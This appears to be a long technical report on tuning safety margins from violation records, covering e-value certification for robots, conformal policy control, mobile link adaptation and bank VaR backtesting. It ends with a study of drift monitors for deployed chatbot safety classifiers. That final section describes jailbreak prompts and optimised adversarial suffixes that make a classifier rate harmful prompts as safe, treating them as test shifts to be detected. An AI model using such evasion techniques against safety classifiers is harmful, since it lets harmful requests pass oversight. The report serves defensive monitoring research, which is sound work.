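*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that the classical calculation shows only how unlikely a clean record would be if the true rate were at or above a given value. Rejecting a rate at the 5% level therefore doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being lower. A Bayesian analysis does give that probability, but it needs a starting belief about the rate, which can be hard to justify.

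### Testing by betting

The 299-step test stops working if someone watches the record continually and restarts the count after each violation. With a true violation rate of 1%, a clean run of 299 steps appears after about 1,900 steps on average. Even a robot with a 2% rate would pass after about 21,000 steps on average, or 70 minutes. Scientists make a similar mistake. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

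Ramdas and colleagues describe tests that remain valid however often someone checks the data and whenever they stop. These anytime-valid tests work like a series of bets. A sceptic who doubts that the violation rate is at least 1% starts with $1 and bets before each step that no violation will occur. The odds are fair for a rate of exactly 1%, so a winning stake of 99 cents returns $1. If the sceptic stakes everything each time, the $1 grows to just over $20 after 299 steps without a violation, but the first violation loses it all.

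If the rate is 1% or more, no betting strategy makes money on average. A sceptic who starts with $1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, because otherwise stopping there would leave the sceptic with more than $1 on average. This holds no matter when the sceptic checks the record. The amount each starting dollar has become is called an e-value, and an e-value of 20 rejects the hypothesis at the 5% level. Restarting the count after a violation invalidates the 1 in 20 limit because it gives a bankrupt sceptic another free dollar.

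A sceptic can survive violations by staking less. With half the money at stake, each clean step multiplies it by about 1.005 and each violation halves it. A clean record then has to last 595 steps, but a violation costs only as much as 138 clean steps earn. The best stake depends on the true rate, as does the time the test takes:

| True violation rate | Best stake | Average steps to reject a rate of 1% |
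|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | about 450 |
| 0.5% | 50% | about 1,900 |
| 0.9% | 10% | about 57,000 |

A system whose violation rate is just below its limit has to wait a very long time before it can relax its caution. A rule that requires a test before relaxing usually keeps the violation rate well below the limit, so it gives up some efficiency that the basic rule would gain.

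### What the test assumes

The betting argument works even when steps aren't independent, as long as the hypothesis being tested puts the chance of a violation at 1% or more at every step, given everything that has happened so far. But rejecting this hypothesis shows only that the chance was below 1% at some point. Suppose a robot spends six days in an empty hall without a violation, then has violations on 7% of its steps on the seventh day. It passes the test within the first minute of the week, even though its average rate for the week is 1%.

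Clusters of violations cause a similar problem. If violations come in runs of ten steps, as they might when someone walks alongside the robot for two seconds, then at an average violation rate of 1%, a new run starts on only about one step in 1,000. The robot then has about a 74% chance of completing 299 steps without a violation. Counting each encounter with a person, rather than each measurement, would help, but collecting 299 encounters takes much longer.

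An assessor who doubts that tests are independent may even lose confidence as clean results accumulate. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives an example in which a very long clean run may suggest that the tests keep repeating each other rather than that failures are rare. The problem disappears if the assessor thinks the software may have no faults at all, but the paper describes that possibility as unrealistic for self-driving cars, which rely on imperfect machine learning.

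### Certifying a smaller margin

*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) uses such bets to decide when a robot may narrow its margin. The robot calculates a safety value, based mainly on its clearance from obstacles, and predicts this value after its next action. The margin has to cover any amount by which the actual value falls below the prediction. The robot starts with a maximum margin known to be large enough and tests seven smaller candidates, from 30% to 90% of the maximum.

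For each candidate margin, the robot bets against the hypothesis that the shortfall has at least a chance α of exceeding that margin. In one example, where α is 10%, a shortfall within the margin multiplies the robot's money by 1.05 and a larger one multiplies it by 0.55. After 62 successes in a row, the money has grown more than twentyfold and the candidate receives a certificate. The robot can measure the shortfall whatever margin it is using, so it can collect evidence about a small margin before relying on it.

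The chance that any candidate ever receives a false certificate is at most δ, which the designer chooses. But a certificate shows only that the risk was below α at some time during the test. In a simulation of stock losses with α = 5%, one margin received a certificate on day 725, and its risk later rose back above 5%.

The controller needs a known bound on how much the risk could have increased since the test. It uses a certified margin only if α plus this possible increase is at most a second limit, α₀. Otherwise, it returns to the maximum margin. It also starts new tests at regular intervals to use recent data. Each new test needs stronger evidence than the one before, which keeps the total chance of a false certificate at or below δ.

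If these assumptions hold, with probability at least 1 − δ the risk stays at or below α₀ at every step, whereas adaptive conformal inference controls only the long-run average. Trakas and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated wheeled robot in a maze, running each method 200 times. They set α₀ to 30%, α to 25% and δ to 20%. They counted a violation whenever the safety value fell faster than the controller allows, even if the robot did not collide with anything.

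| Method | Average margin, as a share of the maximum | Steps with a violation | Runs in which the risk exceeded 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Certified, loose bound on risk increase | 97% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Certified, tight bound on risk increase | 52% | 7.4% | 0% |
| Basic rule applied to the cut-off | 50% | 8.0% | 65.5% |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 22% | 15.8% | 99.5% |

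With the tight bound, the certified method had almost the same average margin as the basic rule. The robot took 51.3 seconds with the certified method, 51.2 with the basic rule and 54.4 at the maximum margin. But with the basic rule, the risk exceeded the limit at some point in about two-thirds of the runs. This doesn't mean that the basic rule or adaptive conformal inference malfunctioned, because both were designed for a 30% average.

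A limit of 30% per step is very loose and guarantees little about the safety of a whole run. The paper's bound on the chance of leaving the safe region reaches 100% within five steps of the earliest possible certificate, although no robot with a certified margin hit anything in these simulations. A stricter limit would take longer to test. With α = 1% and δ = 5%, no certificate could be issued before step 299, but the robot needed only about 272 steps to get through the maze at the maximum margin.

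The method also depends on knowing how fast conditions can get worse. In another version of the maze test, the certified margin averaged 62% of the maximum. When the researchers let the disturbances change ten times as fast, the margin stayed at almost 100%. When they then ignored possible increases in risk, the margin fell to 66%, but the risk exceeded the limit in 12% of runs.

### Learning from a safe policy's data

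A new policy has no record of its own. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use the record of an older, safe policy to decide how far the new one may depart from it. They mix the two policies by taking, for each action, the smaller of

new policy's probability and β × safe policy's probability

and then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. A small β reproduces the safe policy, and a large β reproduces the new one.

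For example, suppose the safe policy takes a shortcut 10% of the time and the new policy takes it 80% of the time. With β = 2.5, the mixture takes it about 56% of the time. If the shortcut leads to a violation 10% of the time and the ordinary route 1% of the time, the violation rate is 1.9% for the safe policy, 6% for the mixture and 8.2% for the new policy. A designer who accepts 6% would choose β = 2.5.

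These rates are unknown in practice, so the method estimates them from past outcomes, giving more weight to actions that the mixture would choose more often. To be cautious, it adds one imaginary outcome with the worst possible loss. It starts with a very small β and raises it until the estimated violation rate passes the accepted level, then uses the last value that kept the rate within that level. If the safe policy hardly ever tried an action, the mixture can choose it only rarely, so the system stays cautious where there is little evidence.

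The guarantee limits the expected loss to the accepted level plus an extra term, which is larger if replacing a single data point would change β a lot. It holds only if the safe policy meets the accepted level and the mix of situations doesn't change. It also applies only to the average over situations, so the violation rate can be higher in some of them. The exact weights would take too long to compute, so the experiments use approximations.

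Prinster and colleagues tested the method by using it to choose training data for three prediction tasks. Some data points were off limits, and the accepted violation rate was 20%. The method kept violations at that level while the prediction error fell. In some cases, the final error was lower than with the unrestricted policy.

In another experiment, a small language model searched for better sequences in a simplified molecular design problem. Without control, the share of unusable sequences rose above 80%. The method kept this share near the chosen limit, and limits above 60% led to slightly better final results than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. This is encouraging for tasks where a failure only wastes an attempt, but a designer could hardly accept a 60% failure rate if failures hurt people.

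They also developed a related method for thresholds instead of policies, and used it to remove doubtful claims from a chatbot's medical answers. For every target they tried, the method held the share of false claims among the remaining ones at or below the target. It kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives, and often many more.

### A floor on the margin

A simpler safeguard is a minimum margin that no clean record can reduce, as in bank capital rules. In adaptive conformal inference, this means capping the working level. In the earlier example with a 1% target, the level rose so high during a long quiet period that 99 misses in a row were needed to bring it back down. With a cap of 0.02, two misses are enough.

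The cap can only make the rule more cautious, so the upper limit on misses still holds. The cap does remove the lower limit, but that doesn't matter if the target is meant as a maximum.

A cap on the level may not be enough, because even a cautious quantile gives a small margin if all the recorded errors come from an easy period. Setting a minimum margin in centimetres avoids this, but the designer has to base it on something other than the violation-free record, such as the robot's stopping distance. The drawback is that the robot takes detours when the hall is busy.

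### Slower loosening

It seems natural to make a rule safer by loosening more slowly, but this can change the target rate. Suppose the margin grows by u after a violation and shrinks by d after a clean step. It stays level on average when the violation rate is

d/(u + d)

With u = 9 centimetres and d = 1, the rate is 10%. Halving d to 0.5 or doubling u to 18 lowers it to 5.3%. Either change sets a stricter target and makes the margin permanently wider, even though the margin still shrinks during a quiet period. To slow the loosening without changing the target, the designer would have to reduce both steps by the same factor, which also slows the response to violations.

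Another option is to limit how far the level can rise in a day. With a limit of 0.01 a day, the level would take 49 days to climb from 0.01 to 0.50, instead of 33 clean minutes. That gives people time to notice a broken sensor, but it doesn't stop the drift, and the robot takes longer to benefit when conditions really have improved. The limit should apply to the net rise since the start of the day. If it applied to the sum of all upward steps, 200 clean steps would use it up in 40 seconds, and the level could only fall for the rest of the day.

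Developers can also slow the spread of a new system. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", which Bishop and colleagues developed for self-driving cars. Deploying the cars in stages limits the risk at first, and safe operation gradually supports more confident predictions. Koopman and Wagner also see a role for small pilot deployments.

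### Resets after a change in conditions

If a clean record comes from an easy period, the system can return to its original margin when conditions change. But someone has to notice the change, and a reset discards evidence that may still be useful, so it helps to know which changes matter. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points to statistical tests that look specifically for changes that worsen performance, so that harmless ones don't trigger an unnecessary response.

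An assessor can also keep part of the old evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) describes a self-driving car that has driven safely in winter and now faces summer conditions. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, partly because difficult situations make up 9% of summer driving, compared with 14% in winter. The method calculates the lowest confidence in the car's safety that could result from any starting belief that fits the assessor's assumptions.

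In one numerical example, a car moves from winter to summer driving, and an assessor wants to show that it fails in at most one summer situation in 1,000. After 200 summer situations without a failure, confidence is 84.4% with no winter evidence and 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free winter situations. Those 1,000 winter situations can replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter situations add less and less. The exact figures depend on the assessor's assumptions, but they show that an old record may add little even when the new conditions are probably easier. A car moving from summer to winter would have a much weaker case for keeping its record.

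### Near misses as earlier signals

Serious violations may be too rare to test directly, so a system can also watch for events that tend to come before them. Koopman and Wagner recommend safety performance indicators for self-driving cars, as defined in the safety standard UL 4600. These include lagging indicators, such as crashes, which measure past harm, and leading indicators, such as near misses, which help predict future harm. Each indicator is tied to the car's safety case, the argument for why the car is safe enough, so a bad result shows which part of the argument needs attention.

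One of their examples is the ratio of near misses to crashes that a human operator prevented during road tests. They also warn developers against setting low safety goals at launch on the grounds that later updates will fix the faults.

Counting near misses can greatly shorten a test. If a robot has 100 near misses for every collision, a near-miss rate of 1% corresponds to a collision rate of 0.01%. Ruling out that near-miss rate takes 299 steps without a near miss, while ruling out the collision rate directly takes 29,956 steps without a collision. But this method depends on an accurate ratio. If there are only 20 near misses for every collision, the same 299 steps rule out a collision rate of 0.05%, which is five times as high. The ratio can also change when the margin changes, so developers have to keep checking it against actual collisions, which are rare.

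A system can also record how close a robot came to a person, instead of only whether it broke a distance limit. Passing someone at 51 centimetres then counts as a warning, even if the limit is 50. Distance alone is an incomplete measure of danger, because a robot moving slowly at 51 centimetres may be much less dangerous than one moving fast at 80.

People can judge danger that is hard to measure as a distance. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) ask people to watch a robot and stop it when its behaviour looks unsafe, which can be before any collision. Their system then warns when the robot enters a situation similar to one that people flagged. The designer chooses the largest share of unsafe runs that the system may miss, and conformal prediction sets how similar a situation must be to trigger a warning.

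With 25 flagged situations, the lowest miss rate the system can guarantee without giving a warning in every situation is 1 in 26, or about 4%. The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, which depend on how well the similarity measure separates safe situations from unsafe ones. It also covers only situations that people would flag, not dangers they overlook.

False alarms also matter when a system tests for a rise in violations so that it can restore its margin. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) lets the designer choose how much evidence such a test requires early on. If it requires more, a drone that wobbles briefly after takeoff doesn't have to abort its flight, but the test may miss a danger that develops quickly. If it requires less, the system can step in sooner, but the test may raise more false alarms and is less sensitive to problems that develop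 slowly.

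## What do mobile networks and bank capital rules show?

Mobile networks and bank regulators were adjusting caution from counted violations long before adaptive conformal inference appeared in 2021. Mobile networks use failed packets to set how fast they send data to a phone. Bank regulators count the days on which a bank loses more than it forecast, and use that count to set how much capital the bank must hold against trading losses. A busy phone link can record more violations in a second than a bank does in ten years.

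### How a network picks its speed

A mobile base station can send data at many speeds. Higher speeds pack more bits into the same signal but need a clearer channel. According to *SALAD* (Wiesmayr, Maggi and colleagues, 2025), the base station has tables that give the chance that a transmission fails at each speed and each level of channel quality, measured in decibels (dB). It picks the highest speed whose predicted failure rate is no higher than a target, usually about 10%.

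The base station doesn't know the channel quality exactly, because phones report it on a coarse scale from 0 to 15 and the reports can be infrequent and out of date. Since 3G, the standard remedy has been outer-loop link adaptation (OLLA), which adds a correction to the latest report. OLLA lowers the correction after a failed packet, so the base station assumes a worse channel and sends more slowly. It raises the correction slightly after a received packet. Saxena, Tullberg and Jaldén (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Tuning-Free Link Adaptation*, note that 4G and 5G networks adopted OLLA too. The mechanism dates from the 1990s, when engineers used it to control transmission power.

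As with a safety margin, the ratio of the two steps sets the long-run failure rate. If a failure lowers the estimate by d and a success raises it by u, the estimate stays level on average at a failure rate of τ when (1 − τ)u = τd, so

u/d = τ/(1 − τ)

For a 10% target, the upward step must therefore be one ninth of the downward step. *LOLLA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives default steps of 0.1 dB up and 1.0 dB down. One failure then cancels ten successes, so the failure rate settles at one packet in eleven, or about 9.1%.

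Wiesmayr and colleagues rewrite the update as

new estimate = old estimate + d/(1 − τ) × (τ − failure)

where "failure" is 1 for a failed packet and 0 for a received one. This is the rule of adaptive conformal inference, with decibels in place of the working level and a step size of d/(1 − τ). The same arithmetic limits the long-run failure rate. With the default steps, if the correction ends within 20 dB of where it started, the failure rate over 10,000 packets is within 0.2 percentage points of 9.1%. But if even the slowest setting fails, as it might in a lift, the correction can keep falling, and if the fastest setting always works, it can keep rising. The software therefore has to limit it in both directions.

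### The weaknesses of a fixed step

OLLA has the usual trade-off between fast correction and stability. If the estimate starts 10 dB too low, the default rule needs 100 received packets to correct it, and a short connection may end before then. Larger steps would correct the error sooner but make the transmission speed swing more, even on a steady channel.

Delay makes this worse. If the channel deteriorates by 1 dB while five packets are on their way, and all five fail, OLLA lowers its estimate by 1 dB for each. It ends up 4 dB too low and needs 40 successes to recover. The delayed version of adaptive conformal inference avoids this by spreading the five outcomes over five separate levels.

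OLLA also gets only one bit of information from each packet. Wang and colleagues replace OLLA with a neural network that also uses detailed channel measurements, and train it with a penalty weight that rises when failures exceed the target. In simulations, the neural network delivered between 15% and 92% more data than OLLA, and the advantage was generally larger when the channel changed faster.

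### What SALAD changes

SALAD, the method of Wiesmayr and colleagues, makes the size of each step depend on how surprising the outcome was. The estimate changes in proportion to

predicted chance of failure − failure

If the base station predicted a 10% chance of failure, a failure lowers its estimate of the channel nine times as much as a success raises it. If it predicted a 95% chance, a failure barely lowers the estimate, while a success raises it sharply because it shows that the channel is much better than the base station assumed.

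To get such informative outcomes, SALAD sometimes tries a speed that it predicts will fail. It does this only when recent failures have been rarer than predicted, but the test is very lenient. If each of the last 15 packets had a 10% predicted chance of failure, SALAD passes the test with at most one failure, which happens about 55% of the time even when the estimate is exactly right. After passing, it tries a faster setting with a probability of 15%. Such weak evidence would not justify letting a robot pass closer to people, but here a wrong guess only loses a packet. A running total of failures above or below the target keeps the long-run failure rate near 10%.

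Wiesmayr and colleagues tested SALAD on a real 5G link to an ordinary phone. In a chamber that absorbs radio echoes, a rotating table moved a panel in and out of the signal's path every eight seconds. Both SALAD and the default OLLA held the long-run failure rate at 10%. As the signal improved, SALAD's short-term failure rate rose to about 13.5%, while OLLA's fell below 10% because it was slow to use the better channel.

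The performance score multiplies the amount of data delivered at the first attempt by the efficiency of the chosen setting. SALAD's score was about the same as the default OLLA's with light traffic, 8.8% higher with medium traffic and 14.4% higher with heavy traffic. The gain in data speed alone was probably smaller, because SALAD also tended to choose more efficient settings, which count separately in the score.

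A version of OLLA with half the default step matched SALAD under medium and heavy traffic. Under light traffic, however, feedback arrived less often, so that version adjusted too slowly and missed its failure target. SALAD's main advantage is therefore that one configuration worked at all three traffic levels.

### Why networks accept so many failures

A phone link can tolerate a 10% failure rate that would be alarming for most machines, because the receiver can detect a damaged packet with a checksum and request it again. A failure usually uses only a little extra time and capacity, while avoiding failures can mean sending data more slowly. Suppose a slow setting carries 100 units of data per second and loses 2%, while a faster one carries 115 and loses 10%. The faster setting delivers 103.5 units per second and the slower one delivers 98.

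More failures can sometimes do harm. Wiesmayr and colleagues point out that TCP, which controls much of the internet's traffic, can mistake packets lost on the radio link for congestion and slow down unnecessarily. Saxena and colleagues cite analyses that found the target failure rate should be lower when the signal is better, though 10% generally works.

At a 10% failure target, an ordinary phone link that carries 1,000 packets a second records about 100 failures a second, so a full second without any would be strong evidence that the channel has improved. If outer-loop link adaptation (OLLA) relaxes too early, the next few failures correct it within a fraction of a second, so the problem is minor. Some services need failure rates below 1%. At a 1% target, one failure cancels the adjustments from 99 successes, so OLLA needs many more packets to detect that the channel has improved.

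### Value at risk

A bank observes one outcome per trading day. Before each day, its model estimates the value at risk (VaR), a threshold that the bank's loss should have only a small probability of exceeding. If the one-day 99% VaR is $10 million, the model estimates a 1% chance that the bank will lose more than that in a day. VaR is like the edge of a prediction set, since most outcomes should stay within it.

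Banks often calculate value at risk (VaR) much as split conformal prediction calculates its cut-off. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) covers five large American banks, three of which used historical simulation. Those three applied past market movements to their current positions and took the loss that only 1% of the simulated days exceeded. The five banks' histories covered between one and five years.

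Regulators then check the forecasts. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, calls a day on which the loss exceeds VaR an "exception". Under its current rules, set out in *Internal models approach*, the number of exceptions in the last 250 trading days determines a multiplier on the bank's capital requirement. The requirement is now based on expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, but exceptions are still counted against VaR.

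The table gives the multiplier, along with the chance of each result for an accurate model and for a model whose VaR covers only 98% of days:

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Chance with an accurate model | Chance with a 98% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| Amber | 5 | 1.70 | 6.7% | 17.7% |
| Amber | 6 | 1.76 | 2.7% | 14.8% |
| Amber | 7 | 1.83 | 1.0% | 10.5% |
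| Amber | 8 | 1.88 | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| Amber | 9 | 1.92 | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% |

If days are independent and each has a chance p of an exception, the chance of exactly k exceptions is

C(250, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. With p = 1%, the chances of zero to four exceptions are 8.1%, 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%. They add up to 89.2%, so an accurate model has about an 11% chance of five or more exceptions and a higher multiplier. With p = 2%, the model has twice as many exceptions as it should, yet it stays in the green zone about 44% of the time.

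The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains that it has three zones because any single threshold would either fail too many accurate models or pass too many inaccurate ones. If the threshold were seven exceptions, only 1.4% of accurate models would fail, but 37.5% of models that cover just 97% of days would pass.

The Committee chose the multipliers to bring an inaccurate model roughly back to the 99% standard. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest coverage of 98%. If losses follow a normal distribution, the loss exceeded on 1% of days is about 14% larger than the loss exceeded on 2%. For five exceptions, the Committee raises the multiplier by a similar amount, 13%, from 1.50 to 1.70. Real markets have more extreme days than a normal distribution predicts, which the Committee says also influenced its choice.

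### How the bank rule differs from the basic rule

The multiplier never falls below 1.50, however long a bank goes without an exception, and it is the same for zero exceptions as for four. Under the basic rule, the multiplier would keep falling as long as there were no exceptions. VaR itself has no such floor. In historical simulation, it falls when calm days replace volatile ones in the bank's records.

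An exception counts for 250 trading days. If ten occur in one month, the multiplier stays high for most of a year and then falls quickly as they stop counting, whether or not the bank has improved its model.

The rule also counts a day as an exception if the bank can't calculate its profit or its VaR for that day, so a broken reporting system raises the count. If a trading desk has more than 12 exceptions in a year, the bank must calculate that desk's capital with the regulator's standard formula. This works like a switch to a backup policy, though the threshold is high, since an accurate model would average 2.5 exceptions a year.

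Earlier versions of the count could miss violations. Suppose a bank with a VaR of $10 million loses $11 million on its positions but earns $2 million in fees. Its reported loss is $9 million, so it records no exception. O'Brien and Szerszen note that regulators have required banks to exclude such income from the count since 2013.

### Quiet years and clustered losses

*How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001), the first detailed study of real bank forecasts, examined six large American banks from January 1998 to March 2000. The average exception rate was below 0.5%, less than half the rate the models predicted. But almost all the exceptions occurred between August and October 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt. The exceptions were also severe, with losses averaging about twice VaR at two of the banks.

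The five banks that O'Brien and Szerszen studied showed the same pattern on a larger scale. Before June 2007, most had almost no exceptions. During the financial crisis that followed, exceptions occurred on 2.7% to 4% of days at three banks, and on 5% and 10% of days at the other two. A 10% rate is about 25 exceptions in 250 days, and the red zone starts at ten.

Over the whole period, however, the exception rate at four of the five banks was not significantly different from 1%. Those rates would have satisfied a long-run guarantee, even though the banks held more capital than they needed for years and then had repeated exceptions during the crisis.

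Before the crisis, average VaR was roughly twice the loss that the banks exceeded on 1% of days (the "1% loss"). At the three better-performing banks, average VaR then more than doubled but still reached only 40% to 70% of the new 1% loss. Together, these figures suggest that the 1% loss grew very roughly six- to tenfold. At the other two banks, average VaR was less than 30% of the new 1% loss. Under the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), the multiplier could rise by at most a third, from 3 to 4. That increase could correct a slightly inaccurate model but not an error of this size, so most of the protection had to come from the base multiplier of 3.

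The banks' forecasts took months to adjust because the banks used long data histories and updated their market data with an average lag of about a month. O'Brien and Szerszen compared these forecasts with a GARCH volatility model fitted to each bank's own profits and losses. During the crisis, the model still had too many exceptions, but it had fewer than the banks' forecasts, and its exceptions did not cluster. It also overreacted to large single-day losses.

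The banks were too cautious in calm years for several reasons. Fee income hid some exceptions, and the models simplified how different risks combine. Manganelli (2001), in *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"*, adds that supervisors penalise banks for too many exceptions but not for too few, which gives banks a reason to overestimate their risk.

A bank under pressure can have the opposite incentive. In *Strategic under reporting of bank risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2016) found that a fall in a bank's equity led to substantially more exceptions in the next quarter, especially when the whole financial system was under stress. They attribute this to banks under-reporting risk to save capital. As evidence, they use a point in the Basel rules where the expected benefit of under-reporting changes abruptly. A base station has no similar reason to underestimate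 its failures, because it has to resend the packets anyway.

### March 2020 and after

*An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2017) reports that bank forecasts became too conservative again after the 2007–2009 crisis. Exceptions clustered again in March 2020, when the pandemic hit markets. Federal Reserve data show that they jumped at the start of the month, at both systemically important banks and others, and stayed high until near the end of the month.

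Lynch, Hasan and Siddique (2023), in *Evaluating Banks' Value-at-Risk Models during the COVID-19 Crisis*, found that a trading desk was more likely to have an exception if it had had others in the previous ten business days, and that this link grew stronger during the crisis. The probabilities in the Basel table assume that exceptions on different days are independent. Under that assumption, an accurate model would produce ten or more exceptions in only 0.03% of 250-day periods, but a single shock can produce several close together.

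Most later counts of exceptions were no higher than accurate models would produce. Thirty-six such models would together have about 23 exceptions in an average quarter. *Market knee-jerks keep VAR models on their toes* (2025) reports that about three dozen American banks had at most seven exceptions in total in any quarter from the second quarter of 2020 to the third quarter of 2021. The total then ranged from 10 to 30 until early 2023, and after a quieter period it reached 15 in the last quarter of 2024. The very low counts after March 2020 probably arose because that month's extreme days had entered the historical data behind the banks' VaR and raised it.

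### Can tightening in a crisis make it worse?

A base station that slows down after a failure does not make its own channel worse, but banks' trades may affect the prices that determine their losses. When the capital requirement rises, a bank must find more capital, which is hard in a crisis, or reduce its risk by selling assets. If many banks sell at once, prices fall further, volatility rises and more exceptions follow. Regulators call such a rule procyclical because it amplifies market swings. The basic feedback rule depends on greater caution reducing violations, but here greater caution could increase them, at least for a while.

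The Basel rule also tightens twice in response to the same shock. Suppose a bank's VaR is $10 million and its multiplier is 3, so this part of its capital requirement is $30 million. If volatility doubles VaR, the requirement rises to $60 million. If the bank also has ten exceptions, the multiplier rises to 4 and the requirement to $80 million. *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes both effects in March 2020. The exceptions would have added to an already large rise in capital requirements, but regulators used their discretion to prevent this.

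The European Central Bank (ECB) also intervened on 16 April 2020, temporarily reducing the part of the market-risk requirement that it sets itself. It wanted to limit procyclical effects and help banks keep buying and selling securities for their clients. The law firm Ganado explains in *ECB banking supervision provides temporary relief for capital requirements for market risk* that the cut was meant to offset the rise in the multiplier caused by exceptions. The ECB planned to review the cut after six months, based on volatility.

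Regulators stepped in during March 2020, so that episode can't show how much damage the full increase would have done. The earlier crisis gives only weak support for a strong feedback effect. O'Brien and Szerszen found that the banks' VaRs rose together, as the theory predicts, but over months instead of days. They doubt that such slow changes could have caused the strong market effects that some researchers describe. Their doubt concerns VaR, not the multiplier, which can jump as soon as a supervisor counts the exceptions.

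The Basel Committee foresaw the problem in 1996. It wrote that a sudden change in markets could produce many exceptions for the same reason, and that the supervisor might then only require the bank to update its model quickly. It wanted supervisors to do this only in the most extraordinary circumstances, and otherwise to raise the multiplier automatically after ten exceptions. In the middle zone, the bank had to prove that its model was sound.

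This leniency makes statistical sense, because ten exceptions from one shock are much weaker evidence of a bad model than ten from separate causes. But the two worst banks in 2007–2009 kept having exceptions while their VaR hardly rose, so a supervisor who blamed the market would have excused models that were failing to adapt. Supervisors can tell these cases apart partly by checking whether VaR catches up after the shock.

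Relief also gives banks less reason to prepare for a crisis if they come to expect it. A permanently higher multiplier would make the requirement rise less in a crisis. With a constant multiplier of 4, the bank in the example would need $40 million in calm times and the same $80 million in the crisis. Its requirement would double instead of rising by 167%, but the bank would have to hold an extra $10 million in calm times.

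## What happens in deployed machine-learning systems?

Many deployed machine-learning systems never receive feedback on whether they were right, whereas a bank gets its trading result every day and a base station soon gets confirmation of whether a packet arrived. A safety classifier, for example, estimates how likely each prompt to a chatbot is to be harmful. If it lets a harmful prompt through, no error signal follows, because nobody has labelled that prompt. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, points out that a classifier's accuracy could fall from 95% to 80% unnoticed until someone runs a manual evaluation, perhaps weeks later.

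A rule that counts violations can't work here because it has none to count, but a monitor can watch the classifier's scores, which are always available. If this week's scores look different from the calibration scores, the traffic has changed, though the error rate may not have.

### Watching scores instead of violations

Leong's monitor keeps the first 100 scores as a fixed reference and compares them with the latest 100. For every possible score, it calculates the share of each sample at or below that score. The largest gap between the two shares is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic. If 95% of the reference scores are below 0.2 but only 60% of the recent ones are, the statistic is at least 0.35. The monitor raises an alarm when the statistic passes a threshold. Leong set this threshold by running the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts and choosing a value that the largest gap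 rarely exceeded.

The main experiment crossed four classifiers with five kinds of shift, 20 random seeds and two window sizes, for a total of 800 runs. Two of the classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, have 86 million parameters each. The other two, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, are language models about 100 times as large. Each stream was constructed to begin with 500 harmless prompts and then switch completely to 300 examples of one kind, mostly harmful prompts.

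The monitor raised an alarm in all 800 runs. Leong counts 694 of them (86.8%) as valid detections. In the other 106, the alarm came before the shift, or the monitor also raised an alarm on a matching stream with no shift. The missing 13% are therefore false alarms, not shifts that the monitor overlooked. With a window of 100 scores, valid alarms came 39.7 prompts after the shift on average. The delay depended heavily on the combination of classifier and shift:

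| Average delay in prompts | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded harmful prompts | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
| Prompts in Singlish | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
| Harmful text inside long harmless text | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
| Public jailbreak prompts | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
| Prompts with an adversarial suffix | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

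(These averages combine both window sizes. An adversarial suffix is a string of tokens that an attacker optimises to make the classifier rate a harmful prompt as safe.)

The sudden, complete switch makes detection easy. If harmless prompts all score near 0 and shifted ones near 1, the gap equals the share of shifted prompts in the window. In one test with DeBERTa the threshold was 0.292, so 30 shifted prompts in a window of 100 would set off the alarm, which is close to the delays in the table. But if only 12% of the traffic shifts, the gap stays around 0.12 and exceeds the threshold only by chance. In a simulation where 12% of prompts were shifted throughout, the monitor detected the shift in 55% of runs, after 1,421 prompts on average.

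A method called CUSUM detected the same contamination in every run after 88 prompts, and it could detect 4% contamination after about 930. Like the working level in adaptive conformal inference, CUSUM keeps a running total, so small deviations can add up. However, in Leong's two runs of CUSUM on more varied harmless traffic, the false alarm rate went to 100% in one and barely changed in the other.

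### An alarm is not a violation

The table measures how quickly the monitor detects a change, not how quickly it detects errors. A classifier that correctly gave every harmful prompt a high score would also set off the alarm. The long texts show this most clearly. Leong's software cut every text to its first 1,000 characters, so in 200 of the 300 examples the classifier received only the harmless part. The monitor still detected these streams because the harmless wrapping also differed from the reference prompts.

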